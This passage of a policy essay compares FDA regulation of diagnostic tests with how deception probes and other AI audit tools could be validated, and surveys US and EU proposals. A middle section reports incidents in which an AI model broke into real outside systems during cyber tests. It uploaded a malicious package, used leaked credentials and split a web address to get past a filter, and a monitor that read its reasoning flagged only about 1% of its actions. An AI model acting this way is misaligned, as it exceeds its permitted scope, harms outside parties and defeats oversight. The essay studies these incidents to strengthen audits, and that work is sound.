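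In February 2021, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials in charge of devices and diagnostics, called the March policy "flawed" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They said its consequences included inappropriate use of the tests, falsified data and false marketing claims (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). According to MedTech Dive, they also put some of the blame on government officials who promoted antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy. Their main conclusion was that FDA should authorise tests before they go on sale.

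Quartz gives a harsher account, describing "shoddy and even outright fraudulent tests" and reporting that FDA took almost a year to agree with critics. It also highlights the officials' most useful admission, that FDA should have scrutinised the tests more closely because they could not diagnose infection. FDA had relaxed its evidence requirements because it assumed people would use the results cautiously. Employers and politicians instead wanted the tests to show who was immune and could go back to work, but nobody had validated them for that purpose. In May 2021, FDA was still advising against using them to assess immunity after vaccination, in a notice cited in *A Test of the Emergency (Use Authorization)* (2021).

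FDA reversed the policy on 4 May 2020. Commercial makers now had to submit an EUA request with their validation data within ten business days of notifying FDA, although laboratories could still offer their own antibody tests without one (AMA, *What you should know on FDA's new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules*). FDA also set minimums of 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity. Some outside immunologists thought these were too low, and the arithmetic supports them. If 5% of the people tested had been infected, a test that only just met both minimums would give more false positives than true ones.

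Meanwhile, the National Cancer Institute (NCI) was testing the kits independently at its Frederick laboratory. Its standard panel had 30 blood samples known to contain antibodies to the virus and 80 known not to. The negative samples dated from before 2020, which made them reliably negative, and ten of them came from people with HIV, to check whether other antibodies caused false positives. The panel was large enough to expose bad kits but too small to measure accuracy precisely. A kit that got all 110 samples right could still have had a true sensitivity of about 89% or a true specificity of about 95%, the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals.

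FDA authorised a rapid test from Chembio in April. It revoked the emergency use authorisation in June, after NCI's evaluation and Chembio's own data showed more false results than the labelling stated. By then, FDA had also pulled more than two dozen antibody tests that had reached the market under the March policy, according to Citeline's *FDA Yanks Potentially Faulty COVID-19 Antibody Tests*.

The health department's inspector general found that FDA's decision to accept every EUA request led to a record number of submissions, "often low-quality" and from developers who had never dealt with the agency (quoted in MedCity News). The inspector general also criticised FDA for being slow to notice that public health laboratories lacked testing capacity, so the agency was arguably too strict in February and too lax in March. The first mistake probably did more harm, because infections spread undetected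 without a virus test. Getting an antibody test a month sooner gave people little they could safely act on.

### The same virus for every maker

Tests for the virus's genetic material had a different problem. From February to mid-May 2020, FDA authorised 59 of them based on contrived specimens, which makers prepared from different genetic material. Each company could report a limit of detection, the smallest amount its test reliably finds, but doctors couldn't compare the figures between companies.

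FDA therefore made a reference panel and began sending it to makers in May. FDA's *SARS-CoV-2 Reference Panel Comparative Data* describes its five tubes. The first held heat-killed virus at a stated concentration, which the maker diluted in uninfected patients' samples until its test began to miss it. The maker then confirmed the limit on the other four tubes, whose contents only FDA knew. The panel also included the related MERS virus, to catch tests that reacted to the wrong target. FDA published the limits side by side, in detectable units per millilitre:

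| Sample | Most sensitive test | Least sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| **Swab in liquid** | 180 (PerkinElmer and Viracor) | 600,000 (Boston Medical Center) |
| **Dry swab** | 60,000 (Cue Health) | 540,000 (Quidel) |
| **Saliva** | 600 (Quadrant Biosciences) | 180,000 (Express Gene) |

The least sensitive test that FDA authorised had a limit of detection about 3,300 times that of the most sensitive. The median for swabs in liquid was 5,400, and about one test in eight had a limit of 180,000 or more. MedTech Dive cites a study that linked a tenfold higher limit to a 13% rise in the false-negative rate. If that means 13 percentage points and holds across the whole range, the least sensitive test would miss nearly half of the infections that the most sensitive one caught. Some less sensitive tests were still worth having, such as Abbott's ID NOW, which had a limit of 300,000 but gave results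 in minutes.

The makers ran the panel themselves, and not all of them cooperated. By the end of October 2020, the makers of 181 tests had received the panel, but about 25 of those tests had no data. The makers of another 16 tests had never supplied a shipping address. The panel also contained only one strain of the coronavirus, which lacked the mutations that had appeared since.

A respectable limit of detection doesn't guarantee good results in use either. Curative's test had a limit of 18,000, the same as the CDC's original test, yet in January 2021 FDA warned that it could give false negatives. FDA advised limiting the test to people with recent symptoms and having a health worker supervise the swab. The panel could not have revealed a problem with how people collected samples. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation*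 (2021) uses the case to argue for stronger oversight.

### FDA's rules for the next emergency

Under guidance from September 2025, which CLP summarises, FDA will decide whether to let companies sell unauthorised tests again by considering how urgently people need tests, how risky the tests are, whether authorised alternatives exist and whether other measures can limit the harm from false results. The March 2020 policy would have done badly on the last point, since a line on the label was nearly the only safeguard.

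Separate guidance covers the evidence. FDA published a draft in January 2025 and the final version in 2026, cutting the number of analytical tests it asks for, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*. The draft, FDA's *Validation of Certain In Vitro Diagnostic Devices for Emerging Pathogens* (2025), had 15 headings for analytical studies. Fewer studies need not mean worse tests, because some of the 15, such as electromagnetic compatibility, say little about whether a test can find a virus. (The draft did not cover antibody tests at all.)

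The draft also recommended a clinical study with at least 30 positive and 30 negative specimens. To explain the minimum, FDA cited a COVID-19 test that detected all 12 positive specimens in its maker's first study. After 12 more positives, its overall detection rate was 71%, which means it missed seven of the second 12. If the misses had been spread at random over the 24 specimens, the chance of all seven falling in the second 12 would have been about 1 in 440. The first 12 were probably easier to detect, so asking for more specimens of the same kind would not have helped.

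Early in an outbreak, the draft allowed contrived specimens, but at least 20 of the 30 positives had to be within a factor of two of the limit of detection. The maker would normally have to follow up by testing patients' specimens once these became available. FDA had also learned to be careful about the materials used for validation. Some makers of COVID-19 tests had used synthetic DNA or short fragments of RNA, and when FDA had them repeat the work with more realistic material, some of the tests proved unacceptably poor.

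### Provisional acceptance for the example probe

AI developers also make safety decisions in a hurry and with immature tools, so an official body might want something like an emergency use authorization for audits. But a developer can usually postpone a release, while a virus spreads whether or not anyone has a test for it. Developers will object that a less careful rival may get ahead in the meantime. That is a fair reason to review tools quickly, but it does not make a weak tool's results more reliable. The case for emergency use is much stronger when a model is already in public use and starts to behave suspiciously, because an unproven probe that helps staff find the worst transcripts that day is better than nothing.

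Provisional acceptance should therefore cover only statement A, under which reviewers read what the probe flags and nobody treats a low score as reassurance. The antibody tests carried a similar caution on their labels, and many people ignored it. The developer should have to agree to the restriction in writing before the audit, and afterwards publish how its board used the result.

The acceptance should also expire, perhaps after six months or when the developer replaces the model, whichever comes first. Renewal would require new data. Without an expiry date, a firm whose probe is already in use has little reason to pay for the larger study.

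For minimum data, the body could borrow FDA's 30 positives and 30 negatives, but count models instead of answers, since answers from one model are not independent. It could also copy the rule about difficult specimens. The example probe's limit of detection is about 74 deceptive tokens in a 400-token answer. In at least 20 of the 30 flawed models, the lies should take up no more than about twice that, or 148 tokens of such an answer, so that the firm can't pass by using only long, obvious lies. As a condition of acceptance, the firm would later have to test the probe on lies that developers had confirmed from logs.

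The certifying body would need the power to withdraw its acceptance of a tool, and a public register that separates tools it has accepted from tools whose makers have only notified it. Withdrawal should also trigger a review of earlier decisions that relied on the tool. When FDA pulled an antibody test, people who had already received a result might never hear about it. The certifying body would have far fewer customers to contact, and could require each board to carry out the review.

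### Who could hold a secret panel?

The blinded panel would be the most useful thing to copy, because it would let developers compare audit tools on the same material. FDA could send the same samples to every test maker because a virus sample works with any test for that virus. But a panel of flawed models built from one company's model can't directly test a probe made for another company's model, because the models' activations differ.

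One cheap solution is to build the panel from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Each firm would train a new probe on the clean version using its normal procedure, and the panel's holder would run that probe on the secret versions. This would compare firms' procedures fairly, though a procedure that works on the open model might fail on a frontier model. The better solution is to plant the flaws in the developer's own model, but the holder needs that model's weights to do so.

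Neither the developer nor an audit firm should be in charge of the panel, as with the proficiency rounds for audit teams. A government laboratory with secure computers seems the best choice, much as NCI could judge antibody kits because it had the staff and samples but no kit of its own on the market. Developers may refuse to hand over their weights for fear of theft. The laboratory's staff would then have to build the panel on the developer's computers, where it would be much harder to keep the flaws secret from the developer's engineers. In either case, the laboratory should run the probes itself, so that firms cannot withhold bad results as some makers of COVID-19 tests could.

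Repeated use would gradually make the panel less reliable, even if nobody leaked it. Suppose a probe must catch 24 of 30 flawed models to pass. A probe with a true detection rate of 70% would pass about 16% of the time. If the firm could submit five retrained versions with the same true rate, and their results were independent, there would be about a 58% chance that at least one passed. The holder should limit the number of attempts and report only total scores, because the firm could use a list of missed models to decide what to train on next.

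The flawed models would stay useful only until the developer released a new model, perhaps within months. The recipes for planting the flaws (the training data and instructions) could last longer, because the laboratory could apply them to each new model and check that it had the flaw. Unlike the flaws in the proficiency rounds, the recipes would have to stay secret after use. Even then, the panel would gradually become outdated, as FDA's single strain did. The 2025 draft recommended that makers check their tests against new variants every month. A panel for audit tools would need new recipes whenever researchers confirmed a kind of deception that the old ones did not cover.

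## Surveillance after marketing, and changes to the test

Some faults appear only after a test goes on sale. In its first month, a popular test may be used on more patients than in all its studies, by less practised staff and with new reagent lots. FDA therefore requires makers, for as long as they sell a test, to report harm, correct faults, and return to FDA before making certain changes. It sometimes also requires further studies.

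### Reports, recalls and ordered studies

Under part 803 of title 21 of the federal regulations, a maker must tell FDA within 30 calendar days of learning, from any source, that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause such harm. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives a shorter limit of five working days for events that FDA has specified and for those that require action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

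The maker does not have to prove the cause before reporting. A test can count as having contributed to harm through bad labelling, a user's mistake, or a wrong result that led to the wrong treatment. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker.

If the maker corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk, it must tell FDA within ten working days. Makers start most recalls themselves, though FDA can order one. Recalls are numbered in the opposite order to device risk classes, from class I, which involves a reasonable chance of serious harm or death, to class III, which is unlikely to involve any harm. Users don't always have to stop using a recalled product or return it, according to RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, and new instructions may be enough.

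Section 522 of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act lets FDA order a follow-up study of some class II and class III devices, for example when a failure would probably have serious health consequences. The maker has 30 days to propose a study and 15 months to start it. In 2015 FDA ordered studies from three makers of duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat to reach the bile ducts, after patients caught infections from them. Interim results in 2018 showed dangerous germs on up to 3% of the cleaned scopes sampled, though FDA had expected less than 0.4%. FDA could not have learned that figure from reports of infections, because a hospital seldom knows which scope infected a patient.

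### A lead test that read too low

Lead can damage a child's brain without causing obvious symptoms, so doctors rely heavily on blood tests to detect it. Magellan Diagnostics made a popular family of these tests called LeadCare. According to the US Justice Department, the company learned in June 2013 that its new model, LeadCare Ultra, could give falsely low results. It put the model on sale late that year without telling the FDA about the problem.

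Customers then found the problem themselves and complained. In November 2014 Magellan advised them to let samples stand for 24 hours before testing. The fault also affected the older LeadCare II, which was used for more than half of the country's lead tests. Most of those tests used blood from finger pricks, where the problem did not arise. On 17 May 2017, almost four years after the first signal, FDA warned laboratories not to use any LeadCare test on blood drawn from a vein, and a recall followed. The CDC advised retesting children under six if a LeadCare test on blood from a vein had given a result below 10 micrograms per decilitre. FDA later linked the error to a chemical from the rubber stoppers of some collection tubes.

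Prosecutors said tens of thousands of children and other patients may have received falsely low results. In 2024 Magellan agreed to pay $42 million and plead guilty to failing to file device reports.

Doctors would have discovered a falsely high result much sooner, because they usually confirm a high lead level with a second test, often by another method, but send a child with a low level home without one. With many other tests too, false positives are discovered sooner than false negatives, because only a positive result leads to further checks that can expose a mistake.

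Even known problems often go unreported. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990. Some reports from device makers still arrive late. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million reports that makers filed between 2019 and 2022. Only 71% had clearly arrived within 30 days, and 9% took more than six months.

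These losses multiply. Suppose a test misses 500 cases in a year, doctors discover one miss in ten, and somebody reports one discovery in ten. FDA will receive five reports and may reasonably think the test is working well.

### Changes that need a new review

The maker of a test with 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. It can make smaller changes without a new clearance if it records its reasons in its own files. A test with full approval needs a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

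This works badly for software that its maker expects to retrain several times a year. In 2022 Congress let FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, under which the maker and FDA agree on future changes during the original review. Under FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should include a list of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of their risks. The protocol covers the training data, the retraining method, the pass marks, and how users will learn about the update. For example, a company whose software finds bleeding on brain scans could agree with FDA that it may add training images from a new scanner if sensitivity on a fixed set of scans stays above a stated level. The ordinary rules still apply to any change that fails the protocol or isn't listed in the plan.

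A change plan doesn't help when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because COVID-19 had altered the mix of patients and the alarm was going off too often. On 30 September 2025 FDA asked the public how to detect, assess and limit changes in the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). FDA said the request followed up on a November 2024 meeting of outside advisers. FDA proposed no new duties in the request, so for now most makers can decide for themselves how closely to watch a device in use.

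### Reporting a model that misbehaved

For an audit tool, the main event to report would be clearing a model that later misbehaved in a way the tool should have detected. Another would be a wrong flag that delayed or blocked a release. A malfunction, such as reading the wrong layer, should be reported even if somebody noticed it in time.

AI developers have no standard form for such reports, but an assessment Anthropic published on 9 September 2026 shows what one could contain. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

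In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

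Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as the investigation went on. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, followed a search of about 141,000 transcripts. At that stage Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and it added recklessness and biased reasoning to its explanation.

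The evidence for bias is fairly strong. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

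The first search had also missed an incident. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Because a first search can miss incidents, a reporting rule should require a quick first report and then supplements when the reporter learns more, as FDA's does.

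Some of the most useful results came from running existing safeguards on the transcripts afterwards. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real. It flagged about 50% when it read the actions alone. With a second model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning.

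The assessment is more thorough than most device reports, but a company wrote it about its own product and chose when to publish it. Outside testers can provide a check, much as hospitals do for the FDA. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the permitted scope in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. An audit scheme should require reports from such testers as well as from developers and audit firms.

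### What the audit tools had shown beforehand

Anthropic had used interpretability tools on Mythos 5 before releasing it and found related behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 9 June, describes probes for dishonesty, recognition of tests and reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded). Anthropic ran the probes on every training transcript during most of the later stages of training. An AI investigator then examined the worst transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into short descriptions in English.

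In one test, the system prompt forbade direct internet access and a filter blocked web addresses. Mythos 5 wrote that it was only checking whether the network was reachable, then split a web address into fragments to get past the filter. The autoencoder's output described this as a deliberate trick. According to the card, the model occasionally took reckless actions while its activations indicated that it knew they were off limits. Anthropic still rated the overall alignment risk as very low.

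So the tools had found a milder form of the problem, but nobody could tell from their results how far the model would go. Anthropic says its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. This resembles spectrum bias, with mild cases in the study and severe ones in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Mythos 5.1, raised the risk rating from very low to low because of the incidents.

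Interpretability analysis after the incident gave only weak evidence about it. In 44 of 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because the autoencoder can invent things. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for transcripts where the environment really was simulated, so we can't tell whether 19% is high.

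The example probe might well have given the whole transcript low scores, because it is designed to detect only attempts to mislead the user, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. If Mythos 5 did not know, low scores would have been correct, but a board that took them as a sign of general safety would still have been badly misled. An incident report should therefore include the tool's scores on the transcript and an assessment of whether the tool made an error or the event fell outside its intended use.

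### New specimen, new population or new test?

If the developer replaces its model and the audit firm does not alter the example probe, the change can be classified in three ways used in medicine, which require different amounts of work.

If the new model is like a new population, the probe still measures the same thing, but the background conditions have changed. The firm would have to recheck the probe's error rates but could keep most of its analytical studies. This analogy fits a model that has the same weights but now serves different users or has new tools.

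If the new model is like a new type of specimen, more of the old evidence no longer applies. A laboratory that wants to run a spinal fluid test on blood has to find new limits of blank and detection and look for new sources of interference, since blood contains things that spinal fluid doesn't. Training an existing model further has a similar effect. The activations usually keep much of their old structure, so the probe may still work, but honest answers could now score 0.15 on average instead of 0.10.

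A model trained from scratch needs a new test. The probe's weights *w* define one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, and there is no reason to expect the new model to represent deception along that direction. Two unrelated directions in 5,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.014, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The software would still report the old probe's scores, but they would be almost meaningless, and if they all fell below the threshold, the new model would appear completely honest.

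Anyone who wants to apply old evidence to a new model should have to show that it still holds, because a developer can change its training method in an afternoon. Developers may object that successive models share most of their training data and design, and that doctors don't validate a blood test again for every patient. But doctors can rely on the earlier validation because patients share a biology that evolution changes very slowly.

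*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives results from Anthropic's interpretability pipeline for four Claude models. The share of audit transcripts in which recognising a test appeared to shape the model's choices was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The increase could be real, or the pipeline could be less accurate on some models than on others. Suppose it had 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity on Opus 5, which would put the true share at about 26%. If it had the same sensitivity but only 70% specificity on Mythos 5.2, the measured share would be 43% even with no change in the true share. Only validating the pipeline on each model could separate the two explanations.

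A developer's changes to a model should trigger revalidation even when the model's behaviour seems about the same. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less aligned.

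### A change plan for the example probe

The firm could file this plan, which covers only statement A, with the probe's original evidence.

| Change to the model | Medical equivalent | What the firm does before using the probe again |
|---|---|---|
| **Same weights, but compressed or on new hardware** | New instrument | Runs 200 stored transcripts through the model and compares the scores with the old ones |
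| **Same weights, but new users, tools or system prompt** | New population | Scores 2,000 honest answers from the new setting and repeats the fiction and role-play study |
| **Further training of the same base model** | New specimen type | Does all of the above, finds new limits of blank and detection, and tests ten newly planted flaws |
| **New base model or architecture** | New test | Retrains the probe, then repeats every analytical study and the full test on 30 flawed and 30 clean models, plus lies confirmed from logs |
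| **Training that used the probe's scores, or use in a new language** | New intended use | Stops using the probe and applies for a new review |

The plan should also include the pass marks. For example, the firm could fail the probe if it flags more than 115 of the 2,000 honest answers. If the probe's errors are independent, a probe that still had 95% specificity would fail about 6% of the time, and one that had dropped to 93% would fail about 98% of the time. The honest answers should come from tasks whose logs or known solutions show that the model told the truth.

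The probe should catch at least eight of the ten planted flaws. It would pass about 93% of the time if it still caught 90% of such flaws, and about 5% of the time if it now caught only half. But it would also pass 38% of the time if its catch rate had dropped to 70%, so this is a rough check, and the firm should pool the results over several updates. A probe that fails either test moves to the fourth row.

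The plan also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a change. If someone confirms a deception that the probe missed, the firm should report it within 30 days, or within five working days if the model is in public use and the developer may need to restrict it. The firm should then add the case to its test set and check whether earlier audits could have missed the same kind of deception.

The reviewing body should be able to order a follow-up study, as FDA can under section 522, because waiting for such discoveries would work no better than it did for lead tests. Reading cleared transcripts by hand would be slow. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 90% of those, reviewers would need to read about 28,000 cleared answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that the probe missed. AI graders could do a first pass, as in Anthropic's search, provided they don't assume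 the model's own reasoning is truthful.

The firm can't see most changes to a model from outside, so the developer should have to announce each change in advance and send a cryptographic hash of the weights with every release. If the hash changes without an explanation, the firm should treat the model as new and start from the fourth row.

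## Who could accept audit evidence, and the case against an FDA model

No official body in the United States is responsible for accepting or rejecting an evidence file like the example probe's. The White House and members of Congress proposed several plans in 2026 that could create one, but these plans mostly concern who examines a model and whether the examiner is independent of the developer. They deal much less with whether the examiner's tools work. For example, a September letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups calls for mandatory, independent audits but not for checks on the auditors' methods. An auditor with no ties to the developer could still clear a deceptive model by relying on a probe that had learned to detect role-play.

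### The executive order and the Commerce Department's centre

Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they give the model to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

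In the article, Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the agencies could catch a mistake. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

Some secrecy is useful because it stops developers from training models on the test cases. FDA hid the contents of its blinded COVID-19 samples for a similar reason, but it published each test's limit of detection afterwards. Under the order, even the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't work out how often the benchmark misclassifies a model. The scheme also covers hacking ability, not honesty, so it would be of little use to the example probe's makers.

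The Commerce Department's AI centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a more natural body to set audit standards. OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules would make it the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes a draft bill from the same month that would have the centre write voluntary standards for AI security, including on interpretability. That comes close to a mandate for judging audit tools, though developers could ignore the standards.

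The centre's independence is in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, gives the centre's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's draft text on 2 December and Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act a day later.

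| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who examines the model or developer** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What release depends on** | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval for each advanced model | Government safety standards, with a power to block release |
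| **Stage in early December** | Introduced in July, since revised | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three will need a fresh start if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers methods in the most detail. As introduced in July, it would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed verifier. To get a licence, the verifier would submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep its methods up to date. An under secretary at the Commerce Department, advised by expert panels, would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The official would withdraw the licence if the methods became obsolete. The official would also withdraw it if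 models the verifier had cleared turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

The bill could lead to a good system for reviewing audit tools. It lets the under secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, and these could include error rates. But the bill itself does not require error rates, so a verifier could list "activation probes" in its plan without having measured how often they miss a lie.

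The bill's supporters see this openness as a strength. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which also backs the bill, likes that verifiers would compete and could lose their licences if their work failed in the field. They are right that Congress should not choose a testing method, but a performance requirement does not choose one. A rule that a tool must catch 24 of 30 hidden flaws leaves the verifier free to use a probe, a sparse autoencoder or a method not yet invented.

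Waiting for failures in the field is also a slow way to find a bad verifier. If a verifier clears ten unsafe models, and each has a 5% chance of causing a failure that somebody traces back to the audit, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that no such failure occurs and the verifier keeps its licence. Tests that underestimated lead levels stayed in use for years for a similar reason.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a developer to tell the government within 72 hours if a model deceived the developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it would not count. The example probe is designed to detect lies to users, so it would need new validation before anyone used it to detect deception of developers.

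The MONITOR Act would make audit tools more consequential because it would require a model to be approved before release. If a verifier's clean result led to that approval, the tool that produced the result would have the same role as the example probe in statement B and would need equally strong evidence.

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models both before developers used them internally and before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but does not explain how the evaluators would show that their tests work. Government evaluators have no client to please, but if they all used the same faulty probe, they would make the same mistake at every company. Competing verifiers would make more varied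 mistakes, but developers could look for the most lenient verifier.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which is already in force, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to carry out a conformity assessment before sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Makers must also compile technical documentation, including their test methods, metrics and signed test reports. Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

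The makers of most stand-alone systems assess the systems themselves. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, mainly assess certain biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment, such as medical devices. The Act requires makers to document the test method but sets no general minimum for its reliability, so a maker could file the kind of unstable claim that Mahale found in circuit analysis.

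The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to an interpretability audit. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No standard protocol exists for a deception probe, so it is unclear from this wording whether the example probe would be acceptable.

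A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign it promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a result is sound within the test itself, and external validity means it predicts how the model will behave elsewhere. This is close to the medical distinction between analytical and clinical validity. The code also lists model organisms among the methods developers can use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, so it could challenge weak audit evidence. But the Act gives it no procedure for accepting an audit tool in advance.

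### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust:

| Level | Evidence behind the audit | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | The best current practice |
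| **AAL-2** | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| **AAL-3** | Fewer assumptions, with checks across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| **AAL-4** | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might examine model internals, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, and governance documents. They might also interview staff.

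At AAL-1, the example probe's makers might have to accept the developer's word that the weights they tested are the ones it will release. At a higher level they could check, but the extra access would not make the probe more accurate. AAL-4 also concerns deception by the company, and even an honest company could have a model that deceives it too.

In a separate discussion of methods, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should choose their own metrics, protect their tests against gaming, and check that each test measures what it claims to, including in realistic conditions. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, much as the example probe's change plan requires. These principles are sensible, but they leave auditors to decide how much evidence is enough.

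Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect accounting firms. They also suggest an accreditation programme with specialty endorsements. An endorsement in interpretability could depend on results in blinded proficiency rounds.

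Secret test cases could leak when an overseer's staff move to the firms it oversees. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the accounting board planned to inspect. The leaks involved people who had moved from the board to KPMG. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, but the overseer's staff would need them too.

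The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes another safeguard, a federal clearinghouse funded by an opt-in industry fee. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. This would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but auditors could still choose a bad tool unless the standards also covered tools.

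### Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025

An official body would not itself have to write every rule for validating methods. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories, including those that test drinking water, toys and building materials. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine a laboratory's records and watch its staff at work. If the laboratory passes, its accreditation lists the tests it is competent to do, so accreditation for measuring lead in water does not cover measuring lead in paint.

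The standard divides methods much as CLIA does. A laboratory need only verify a published standard method, but it must validate a method it has developed, modified or used outside its intended scope. Validation can include measuring known materials, varying the conditions and comparing results with those of other laboratories. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and manage threats to its impartiality.

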